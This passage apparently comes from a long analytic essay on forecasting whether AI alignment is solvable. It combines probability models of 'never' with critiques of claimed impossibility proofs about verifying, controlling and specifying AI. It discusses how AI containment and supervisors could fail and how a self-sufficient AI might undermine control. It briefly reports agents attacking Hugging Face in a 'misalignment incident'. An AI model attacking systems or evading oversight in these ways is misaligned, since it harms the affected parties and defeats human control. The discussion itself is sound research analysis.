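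| 1/10 | 10% | 83 years | 16% | 63 years |
| 1/100 | 0 | 124 years | 7.5% | 74 years |
| 1/100 | 10% | 164 years | 6.6% | 77 years |

If "never" is given no probability, Laplace's rule is far more optimistic than a first-trial probability of 1/100. With q = 10%, 25 years of failure raise the probability of "never" under Laplace's rule to 74%, so the time to a solution has no median, and its capped mean is longer than with the 1/100 assumption. But the chances of a solution within ten years are almost the same, at 7.1% under Laplace's rule and 6.6% under the 1/100 assumption.

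They nearly converge, as the chances for next year did, because two differences almost cancel. Laplace's rule gives a solvable problem almost four times the ten-year chance that 1/100 gives, but after 25 years of failure it leaves only a 26% probability that the problem is solvable, less than a third of the 88% under 1/100.

Such close agreement is partly luck. With q = 10%, the ten-year chance is

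9b/((b + 2.5)(b + 35)),

which rises to a peak of 16% when b is about 9 and then falls. Laplace's rule, with b = 1, and the 1/100 prior, with b = 99, happen to lie at similar heights on opposite sides of the peak. Changing q separates them. If q is 1%, Laplace's rule gives 22% and 1/100 gives 7.4%. If q is 50%, the order reverses, with 1.0% and 3.3%.

In Davidson's AGI forecasts too, starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible narrowed the differences between the probabilities of AGI by 2036 that resulted from first-trial probabilities between 1/100 and 1/10. So agreement between near-term forecasts is weak evidence that the forecasters agree about whether a solution exists.

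### Conditional dates in surveys

Surveys often ask whether something will happen and, separately, when it will happen if it does. Readers then tend to remember only the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of this kind from April and May 2026. It asked AI experts for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

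The survey also asked when this would happen, assuming it ever did. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading above these results gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits the condition.

Suppose one person held all these views. Their chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%. Their unconditional median would be the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057 or 2058. The correction is modest because 80% is high. If the first answer had been 50% or less, the unconditional median would have been 2100 or later, or would not have existed, while the conditional median could still have been 2050.

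The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, that a panel fails to agree that AGI exists, or that AGI never arrives, so it is not an estimate of q.

Even the 40% is only a rough figure for the panel, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts' probabilities for AGI before 2100 are 60%, 80% and 100%, and their conditional chances for AGI by 2050 are 30%, 50% and 90%, though not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%. If the experts rank in the same order on both questions, their unconditional chances are 18%, 40% and 90%, with a median of 40%. But if the experts who answered 60%, 80% and 100% gave conditional chances of 90%, 30% and 50% respectively, the median is 50%, and if they gave 50%, 90% and 30%, it is 30%. To get the panel's median chance by 2050, an analyst has to multiply each person's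 two answers together before taking the median.

Asking for dates without a condition creates a different problem. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For the 50% point, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000, because a few enormous answers can greatly raise a mean. Some of these may have come from people who doubted that it would ever happen, since someone who gives "never" a 15% chance has no finite answer to the 90% question.

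Earlier analyses of the survey fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. This curve assumes that the event will eventually happen, and it can also understate doubts that a respondent stated outright. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He used more flexible curves that match each answer exactly, but this made little difference to the combined forecast. He also advised against reducing the results to a median year, and suggested giving the dates at which the probability reaches 20% and 80% instead.

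In a forecast, a date given only as ">2100" can also mean "never". In Epoch AI's summary of Davidson's central forecast, the chance of AGI reaches 10% in about 2044, and the entries for both 50% and 90% are ">2100". But the chance never reaches 90%, because Davidson's central case started with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and the years of failure up to 2020 raised that weight.

### Decisions with a deadline

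If a solution is useful only by a fixed date, one that arrives too late is as useless as one that never arrives. Suppose a company needs a method of aligning an AI system before a release in ten years, and finding one is the 25-year problem in the example. With q = 10%, Laplace's rule gives a 7.1% chance of having the method in time, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 6.6%. With either figure, the company should prepare for a release without the method, or for no release, whether the method is impossible or just slow to arrive.

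The difference returns if the company can postpone the release. With a deadline 100 years away, the chance of success is 20% under Laplace's rule and 39% under 1/100. If the company can wait indefinitely and work never stops, the chances rise to 26% and 88%. Extra time is worth much more to someone who thinks the method is merely difficult.

The difference between a late solution and an impossible one also becomes relevant again if a late one still has value. For example, a medical treatment that arrives twenty years after a funder's target date can still save lives. So whether to keep funding the work after a missed deadline depends on how likely a solution is to exist and what it would still be worth.

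## Impossibility results claimed for AI alignment

The claimed proofs that AI alignment is impossible concern different tasks: checking that a program is aligned, keeping it aligned while it rewrites itself, writing down what people want, and controlling a system indefinitely. A proof that one of these tasks is impossible may not apply to the others.

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy has the widest scope. It lists 44 impossibility results relevant to AI, from classical logic to voting theory, and marks 31 as proved, five as proved without full rigour and eight as at least partly unproved. The five include all three of the survey's own theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that the results most damaging to AI safety come from the limits of logical deduction. These rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, but probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The survey also found that some theorems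 are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions, and the same is true of most of the newer results.

### Deciding whether an arbitrary program is aligned

The limits on deduction that matter most here start from the halting problem. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program would ever stop on any input. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D loops for ever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so no program like H can exist.

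In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. (Code length is not such a property, because programs of different lengths can compute the same thing.) The proof is simple for a safety property. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever does something harmful. To find out whether some program x stops, we could write a new program that runs x and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when x stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

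Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in the peer-reviewed paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this reasoning to conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent program by recognising in advance that it will harm people. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also peer-reviewed, argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But unpredictable behaviour need not be unsafe, because it can still stay within limits, just as the roll of an ordinary die is unpredictable but always between one and six.

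Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it answers "safe". A developer who ran only the programs that passed would be protected, but would have to give up some harmless programs that the checker could not classify. The checker's usefulness depends on whether any highly capable program would pass, which the theorem does not determine.

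In the peer-reviewed paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw a negative and a positive conclusion. They define alignment using a judge, a function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns "true" for its output on every input. They assume somebody already has a judge that captures what people want.

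They reach the negative conclusion by imagining a verifier that can tell whether any given model is aligned, then building a model that contains a copy of it. This model runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable outputs. Either way, the verifier is wrong about this model, just as H was wrong about D.

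The proof assumes that the model is arbitrary. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should start from parts that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. A filter is the simplest example. If both the model and the judge always stop, a wrapper can run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a stock one that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts the wrapped system's output on every input. The system may not be very useful, since with a poor model it would mostly return the stock output.

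The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining a judge is the main practical difficulty. The guarantee also covers one output at a time. An AI agent that runs a language model in a loop might never produce a final output for the judge to check, so they propose forcing every run to end with a step counter or similar mechanism.

Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable, but halting alone is not enough. For any program x, we can write another that accepts a whole number n, runs x for n steps, and outputs something harmful if x has stopped by then and something harmless otherwise. This second program always halts, but it is harmless on every n only if x never stops, so no checker can decide the safety of all such programs. The claim holds if inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, because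 then there are only 2ᴸ of them to try, though trying them all may take too long. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer that tested a billion cases a second would need 38 million years to get through that many.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) bases a different objection on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no program can decide, for an arbitrary logical statement, whether it holds in every finite structure. For any program, one can write a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, because a completed run is itself a finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware, so the difficulty remains in another form even if AI is restricted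 to finite machines that halt.

This reply does little to weaken the proposal. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed machine, and a developer who deploys a system needs a guarantee for that system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about arbitrary statements, so it does not rule out proving a particular statement for all finite machines. If the filter works, it works on every machine that runs it correctly. The preprint's other point, that checking even one fixed machine can take impossibly long in the worst case, is fair, and Melo and colleagues say much the same.

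### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, claims that no procedure for checking alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, although a procedure can have any two of these properties. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and it counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance.

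| Property given up | What the developer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Correct verdicts, but sometimes after an impossibly long wait | Exact solvers for small networks |
| Completeness | Certificates that can be trusted, but only for a limited range of inputs | Methods that calculate bounds on a network's output |
| Soundness | Quick verdicts that may pass a misaligned system | Benchmarks, red-teaming and scores based on human ratings |

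The first of Agarwal's two proofs concerns computation. For a common type of neural network, verification is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. For systems that can simulate any computer program, Rice's theorem makes verification undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not such systems, so for them the proof assumes that P and NP differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The proof also describes the worst case, so a network that a developer has designed to be checkable may not be among those that would take far too long to check.

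The second proof concerns limited information, since a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some unaligned system give the same answers. A procedure that uses only the answers must treat both systems alike, so it is either unsound because it certifies both or incomplete because it rejects both.

Agarwal illustrates this with a family of very simple systems. Each has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It takes a number x in the same range and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them.

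But a tester who knows the definition of alignment would try x = 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means it is 0.05 or more. This single test gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. Anyone who can read θ does not need to run a test, because comparing θ with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast.

The example shows that the second proof departs from Agarwal's definition of a verification procedure. Under that definition, the procedure takes the system itself as input, but in the proof it has only the system's test answers. The proof therefore establishes a limit on black-box testing, but not on methods that read a network's weights.

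The same problem affects Agarwal's experiment, which trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that calculates bounds layer by layer could certify this for up to 49% of that region, and it was inconclusive for larger parts. Agarwal takes the shortfall as confirmation of the second theorem, but the theorem does not apply to this method because it uses the network's weights. A computer could also check the whole region exactly, almost instantly. The 32 hidden units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value lies at a corner and only the corners need checking.

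Gumbau Mezquita claims to strengthen the trilemma by deriving it from computational complexity alone, without any limit on sampling. Agarwal's first proof already does this by showing that no sound and complete procedure is tractable. Under both versions, a developer can still give up completeness and accept that some aligned systems will fail the check.

### Certifying systems that rewrite themselves

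A safety certificate for a program may no longer hold once the program changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita claims in a June 2026 preprint that no algorithm can certify in advance that a general AI will stay safe as it modifies itself, and that only narrow AI can have a permanent certificate. In the preprint, alignment means any property of what a program computes, as in Rice's theorem, and self-modification means a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor.

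The theorem has three main conditions:

- The rule's effect depends only on what the old program computes, and not on how somebody wrote the code.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep its safety status after the rewrite. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping that status is a property of what the program computes, and the last two conditions guarantee that some programs have this property and others lack it.

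The third condition assumes much of the problem by limiting the theorem to rules that break safety in at least one case. A developer would look for a rule that never does. Suppose a system could rewrite everything except the filter and step counter that Melo and colleagues propose. It could keep changing forever, and its outputs would still satisfy the judge after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the rule is restricted in this way, but counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The theorem does not show how much capability a system would lose under that restriction.

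The claim about permanent certificates doesn't follow from the theorem either. The theorem is about whether a program "keeps its status", which includes unsafe programs that stay unsafe, but the claim is only about programs already certified as safe. This difference matters in the preprint's own example, where a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule rewrites every program to give no answer for any input except 0. No program is safe after the rewrite, so anyone given a safe program can correctly predict that its successor will be unsafe. The only undecidable question is which programs were safe before the rewrite.

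A weaker claim still holds, because some rules make the question undecidable even for programs that are certainly safe. Suppose that before answering anything, the new program has to search for an input on which the old one outputs 1. It will answer only if such an input exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every old program. The preprint therefore supports the claim that some methods of self-modification are impossible to certify, but not that all useful ones are.

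Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be a general, self-modifying AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor would see only a limited sample of behaviour, and the system could misbehave outside that sample.

This again treats testing as the only kind of checking. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "print 0" can tell that it will never print anything else, whatever the input. The preprint itself describes a method that needs no powerful supervisor. With proof-carrying code, the AI must supply a proof that each action is safe, and a simple fixed program checks the proof. The AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or do not exist, which may be a serious limitation for a system that acts in the physical world.

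### Specifying what people want

All these results assume a definition of aligned behaviour. In the preprint *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can write a complete definition of harm. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a yes-or-no question is the average amount of information in its answer, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between the question and a specification is how much of that information the specification supplies.

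Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. Young's theorem states that if O comes from outside the specification, then

I(O; I) < H(O),

where the left side is the mutual information and the right side is the entropy of O. In other words, the specification always leaves some doubt about what is harmful.

The proof sketch assumes its conclusion in the first step, which is that the true classification, being external, contains information the specification lacks. The second step is that no specification can therefore be complete. But a description can be complete even if the thing it describes is somewhere else. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin in another room and writes down the result correctly, the coin is external to the note, but the note supplies the full 1 bit, so the two sides of the inequality are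 equal.

The weaker statement that I(O; I) is at most H(O) always holds, and it allows a complete specification. This inequality is a mathematical fact that no experiment could contradict, although Young describes it as testable.

Young's argument is stronger where people disagree about what counts as harm. A hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries could minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any individual. If neither choice is correct, there is no single true classification for a specification to match. That is a real obstacle to alignment, but it is a different problem from a specification that falls short of a known truth. Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree, which confuses the two problems. If everyone agrees on which half of a set of cases is harmful, disagreement is zero but H(O) is still 1 bit.

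An incomplete specification may also be good enough. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, and a specification identifies a tenth of all actions as certainly harmless and leaves the rest unclassified. It supplies only about 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether an action is harmful, and Young treats a low ratio as a sign of danger. Yet an AI that took only the listed actions would never do harm. Young similarly recommends that researchers build systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications.

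Developers who cannot write down what people want might try to infer it from what people do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a peer-reviewed conference paper. Because people make mistakes, their behaviour depends both on their preferences and on the process that turns those preferences into actions, which the paper calls a planner. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or have no preference and move out of habit. All three explanations fit every game, so watching more games does not help to tell them apart.

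Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, also fails. Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Explanations such as "this person wants nothing and acts as follows" or "this person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds" contain little else, so they are about as short as a full explanation can be. The true explanation, which includes real preferences and particular human failings, is likely to be longer.

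Brcic and Yampolskiy list this result as proved, and conclude that separating preferences from planning requires assumptions as well as data. This limits a system that learns only by watching, but it doesn't rule out learning what people want. A developer could assume, for example, that people who regret a choice usually made a mistake. The difficulty is finding assumptions that are precise enough for a machine to use and true often enough to rely on.

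The survey reports a similar result for reward corruption, where faulty sensors or a badly chosen reward mislead a system that learns from rewards. No method solves the problem in general without simplifying assumptions, but developers can avoid it with some assumptions and enough cross-checking of the rewards.

### Keeping control indefinitely

Yampolskiy has argued that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. In a survey, he and Brcic point out that his proof covers only explicit control, in which the system carries out every order literally, and that it relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order". The same proof would show that nobody can explicitly control another person, or even themselves. It leaves open whether people could control a system that uses common sense or works out what they meant.

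Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a broader argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. It is informal, and they have set it out mainly in online essays. What they consider impossible is to keep a self-sufficient AI from ever bringing about conditions that would kill all humans, however long it exists. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI is self-sufficient, which means that it can maintain, replace and extend its own hardware without people, and it keeps learning and changing.
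2. Its parts differ and affect their surroundings in many ways. Parts whose effects help them to last or multiply become more common, whatever their designers intended.
3. Artificial hardware needs different conditions from living things, so this selection gradually makes the surroundings better for machines and worse for people.
4. To prevent this, a control system would have to detect, predict and correct the harmful effects, but there are too many possible effects, and they interact in too many ways, for any control system to cover them all.
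5. Harmful effects therefore build up until humans cannot survive.

The first premise limits the argument to self-sufficient AI, which excludes any AI that depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories. The argument therefore leaves open the option of never building a self-sufficient AI.

The mechanism in the second premise comes from biology, where selection works because organisms pass small differences to their offspring. Software can check each copy against the original, which makes inherited changes far rarer than in living things. Ellen and Landry answer that such checks protect code, but selection also acts on hardware and its physical effects. This is reasonable, but it makes the strength of selection an empirical question. The third premise is plausible for an environment that nobody manages, but machines and people could also occupy separate places.

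Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Controlling something does not always require tracking everything it does. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C without tracking air molecules, because it only needs to measure the temperature and correct it. Ellen and Landry would have to show that no manageable set of measurements could be used in the same way to maintain conditions that humans need, such as breathable air and a tolerable temperature. Unlike a room, a self-sufficient AI might interfere with the measurements or the corrections. Whether control fails then depends on how quickly harmful effects arise and how quickly people or other machines can correct them, and the argument includes no estimate of either rate.

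The fifth step also depends on the word "indefinitely". As with the yearly chance of solving a research problem, a constant yearly chance of losing control makes eventual failure certain, but a chance that falls fast enough, perhaps because control methods improve, does not. Even if the chance stays constant at one in a million a year, the probability of losing control within 1,000 years is only 0.1%.

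### Rare but reachable

*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, argues that safe AI policies form a set of measure zero, because a model has a finite number of parameters but must meet safety requirements from an unlimited range of situations. A set of measure zero takes up no room, like a single point on a line. By this argument, someone who chose a model's parameters at random would have no chance of getting a safe policy.

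Even if the safe set has measure zero, nobody builds AI systems by choosing parameters at random. In Agarwal's one-parameter systems, for example, if the tolerance is zero, a system is aligned only if θ is exactly 0, so the aligned set is a single point and has measure zero. A random choice would miss it, but a programmer can set θ to 0. An automatic search that starts at θ = 0.70 and lowers θ by 0.01 whenever this makes the system output 1 on more inputs also reaches 0, in 70 steps. Fitting a straight line to data similarly picks out one best slope and intercept from infinitely many.

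The result also depends on requiring perfect alignment. With a tolerance of 0.05, aligned systems make up 5% of the range in Agarwal's family of systems, and any positive tolerance gives them a nonzero share. Whether the same is true of large AI models depends on how the specification treats small or rare failures.

The rarity of safe systems would still matter if developers had no way to steer towards the safe set, or if the slightest error in a parameter made a safe system dangerous. Those claims about how people design and train systems need their own evidence. A dangerous outcome can also be rare but reachable. An attacker can deliberately search for an input that makes a model misbehave, even if it is so rare that random testing would never find it.

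## How far an impossibility theorem should raise the probability of "never"

A correct impossibility theorem may have little bearing on q, because q concerns the problem that people need to solve and the theorem may concern a harder one. To get from a theorem about AI to the conclusion that alignment will never be solved, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. The theorem is correct.
2. Its assumptions hold for the systems that people will build.
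3. It rules out a kind of thing that safety needs.
4. No less strict version of that thing would do.

If a premise is false, the argument does not support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A flawed argument that alignment is impossible is therefore no reason to think that alignment is possible.

### Correct theorems and real systems

The easiest premise to check is that the theorem is correct, and mathematicians have had decades to check classics such as Rice's theorem. More often, the weak point is how someone interprets the theorem in ordinary language. For example, Brcic and Yampolskiy list a claim that, for certain decisions, no AI can give an explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable. They mark it as unproved because the argument treats an explanation as a formal proof. Formal proofs do have limits, but many explanations, such as a doctor's explanation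 of a diagnosis, aren't formal proofs.

A correct theorem may not apply to real problems. In his "no free lunch" theorems, for example, David Wolpert proved that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely. But real problems have patterns, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better once problems have structure. The theorems therefore don't rule out one method of forecasting the weather being better than another.

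Many alignment theorems similarly concern arbitrary programs, or the hardest program of a given size. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a worst-case result for a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind current language models. Checking even simple properties of these transformers can take memory that grows exponentially.

Großmann argues that a general guarantee should be judged by the worst case, because it has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. This is convincing for rare inputs, since developers can't choose what a system will meet in use. It is less convincing for rare systems, because developers choose what to build and can avoid designs that nobody can check. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable under restricted conditions.

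### What safety needs

Some theorems rule out only one of several safeguards. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some specially constructed language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer who planned to rely on a filter alone would have to change the plan, but could still check the model's actions or limit what it can do.

Other specifications are impossible to meet for reasons that have little to do with AI. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000. Its developers would have had good reason to approve, but if transformers later caused severe harm, people judging by results could call the system misaligned. Nothing can meet a specification that forbids every outcome anyone later regrets, so that impossibility is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

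Safety may also need more than the usual specifications require. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still do harm together. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, groups of agents built from models trained on written ethical principles met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that such studies do not show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. If the broader point is right, safety requires a specification for the whole group of systems and the people around them, and a method of aligning a single model would not be enough.

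How strict the specification must be is a separate question. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but not 100% safe AI, and that safer AI is not enough when the danger is human extinction. His later survey with Brcic leaves open how strong a probabilistic guarantee would be enough.

Großmann gives some reasons to think near-perfect alignment would not be enough. Over millions of uses, even a tiny failure rate produces many failures, and a system that copies itself can spread a single failure widely. Competition may also favour systems that drift from what people intended.

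Whether alignment must be perfect depends on what other safeguards exist, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI systems take a billion important actions a day, and people want the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to stay below 1% a century. If any single failure would be catastrophic, the failure rate has to be below about one in 3.7 quadrillion actions. Testing that many actions at the same daily rate would take 10,000 years, which is too long to confirm the failure rate. If other safeguards stop all but one in a million failures from becoming catastrophic, a rate of one in 3.7 billion is enough, and testing that many actions takes about four days. Großmann is therefore right that rare failures matter, but perfect alignment is necessary only if nothing else can contain a failure.

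### Two theorems that left a useful weaker aim

Computer scientists have often responded to an impossibility theorem by pursuing a slightly weaker goal. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but its text reveals no secrets. In the strongest version, nobody can learn more from the text than from running the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

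The proof uses two contrived programs, which we can call the vault and the tester. The vault contains two long passwords and reveals the second only to someone who enters the first. The tester accepts any program, enters the first password into it, and reports whether the second comes out. Anyone who has the vault's text, however scrambled, can give it to the tester and get a "yes". Someone who can only run the two programs would have to guess a password, and would almost certainly never get a "yes". The scrambled text therefore always reveals something that running the programs does not.

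The same paper proposed a weaker aim. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart in a reasonable time. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published a candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced one whose security depends on well-studied assumptions. The weaker form turned out to be enough for many of the uses cryptographers had wanted obfuscation for. But it isn't guaranteed to hide every secret in every program, and it is still far too slow for everyday software.

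The other example concerns computers that have to agree on something, such as whether a payment went through, over a network where messages can take any length of time. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if even one computer may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the rest will reach agreement. A crashed computer looks like a slow one, so the others can't tell whether to keep waiting. For any such protocol, some pattern of delays can keep them undecided forever.

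The computers can get round this by tossing coins. Michael Ben-Or published such a protocol in 1983, the year Fischer and colleagues first presented their result. The computers could in theory stay undecided forever, but the probability of this is zero. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer instead assumed that delays eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows when or what the limit is. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, although the computers may have to wait for the network to settle down. Many databases now rely on protocols with the same property, because their users need the guarantee against conflicting decisions but can do without a guaranteed decision under every possible pattern of delays.

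### When a weaker aim does not help

The inventors of perpetual motion machines had no such way out. Conservation of energy forbids even a tiny surplus of energy, so asking for less would not have helped. They could have settled for a machine that merely keeps moving, such as a heavy wheel in a vacuum, which can spin for a very long time but slows down as soon as it drives anything. Or they could have let in energy from outside, as in clocks that wind themselves from changes in air pressure, but such a clock is an ordinary engine with an unusual source of power. None of these compromises provides useful work without fuel, which was the reason for wanting the machine.

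The theorems on obfuscation and agreement forbid success in every single case, including contrived programs and endless bad luck. Conservation of energy forbids even the smallest amount of what the inventors wanted. For an alignment theorem, a forecaster should therefore check whether the proof still works if the specification allows a small failure rate, or covers only systems that developers designed to be checkable. The proofs based on the halting problem no longer apply once a checker may answer "don't know", so they look more like the obfuscation theorem than like conservation of energy. (These three cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often a weaker aim turns out to be enough.)

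### Is alignment solvable in principle?

Yampolskiy gives impossibility a high weight. He writes that the control problem is not solvable, and that he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that it could be, even in principle. Much of his case depends on the view that anything less than complete safety is not enough.

Remmelt Ellen, whose argument with Forrest Landry appeared in the previous section, asks only for a guarantee that the chance of AI killing everyone stays below some reasonable limit over the long term, rather than for complete safety. Ellen argues that even this guarantee is impossible for self-sufficient AI. Ellen suggests that safe AGI may be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, but accepts that it could instead be like flight, which seemed impossible but was only very hard.

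If Ellen and Landry are right, choosing a weaker aim can't make alignment of self-sufficient AI possible, because their argument already covers about the weakest specification anyone would accept. But their argument is not yet a proof, and it is much less formal than the theorems, which mostly rule out things that people might manage without.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, says in his essay *AGI Ruin*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, that he is making no strong claim about what is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He is pessimistic because he thinks they have no such textbook, little time, and no second chance if their first attempt with a dangerous system fails.

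Yudkowsky's specification is also very weak. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out some crucial task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. So he could consistently put q near zero and still expect nobody to solve the problem in time. Theorems about perfect alignment should hardly affect his forecast. In 2006 he wrote that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out a knowably low cumulative chance of failure, which is much more than ruling out certainty of success.

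Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects most clearly stated problems to end in either a solution or a proof that there is none. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that many randomly chosen problems about algorithms are impossible, and that many of the others take one, ten or a hundred years of effort. He thought few are possible but take a huge effort, although he mentioned factoring large numbers as a problem people have worked on for a very long time. He gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving alignment on paper in advance. He thought that if alignment turns out to be really hard, the most likely reason is that every clean statement of the problem is impossible, which would leave messier versions that take a lot of work.

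In 2021 Christiano said his research sought a method that would avoid the worst kinds of misalignment whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. He put the chance of finding one that seems to work at 25% to 50%. He would also count finding a general explanation of why no such method exists as a success. A method can work in practice without covering the worst case, so the remaining 50% to 75% is not his probability that alignment is impossible. He said at the time that he saw no good reason to think alignment impossible, and that his optimism came largely from intuition.

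Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his warning that solvable does not mean solved. His optimism draws on how language models have developed since 2022, and that evidence can change. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Großmann notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". The attack shows that developers had not aligned those agents, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could align them.

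### A calculation with three specifications

Much of this disagreement is about which specification would be enough. A forecaster can allow for it by listing several, from the strictest to the weakest:

- **Perfect:** the system never acts against its developers' intentions, whatever the input.
- **Low-harm:** the chance of any serious unintended harm stays below a stated limit.
- **No-catastrophe:** the chance of an irreversible catastrophe stays below the same limit, but lesser failures may be common.

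Each specification gets two probabilities: the chance that it is the weakest one that would be enough for safety, and the chance that it is unattainable. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Specification | Chance that it is the weakest that suffices | Chance that it is unattainable | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Low-harm | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| No-catastrophe | 60% | 10% | 6% |
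| Total | 100% | | 17% |

The total is the probability that alignment good enough for safety is impossible. If a new theorem rules out perfect alignment, the 50% becomes 100%, the first product rises from 5% to 10%, and the total rises from 17% to 22%. If the forecaster is only 80% sure that the theorem is correct and applies to real systems, the total is 21%.

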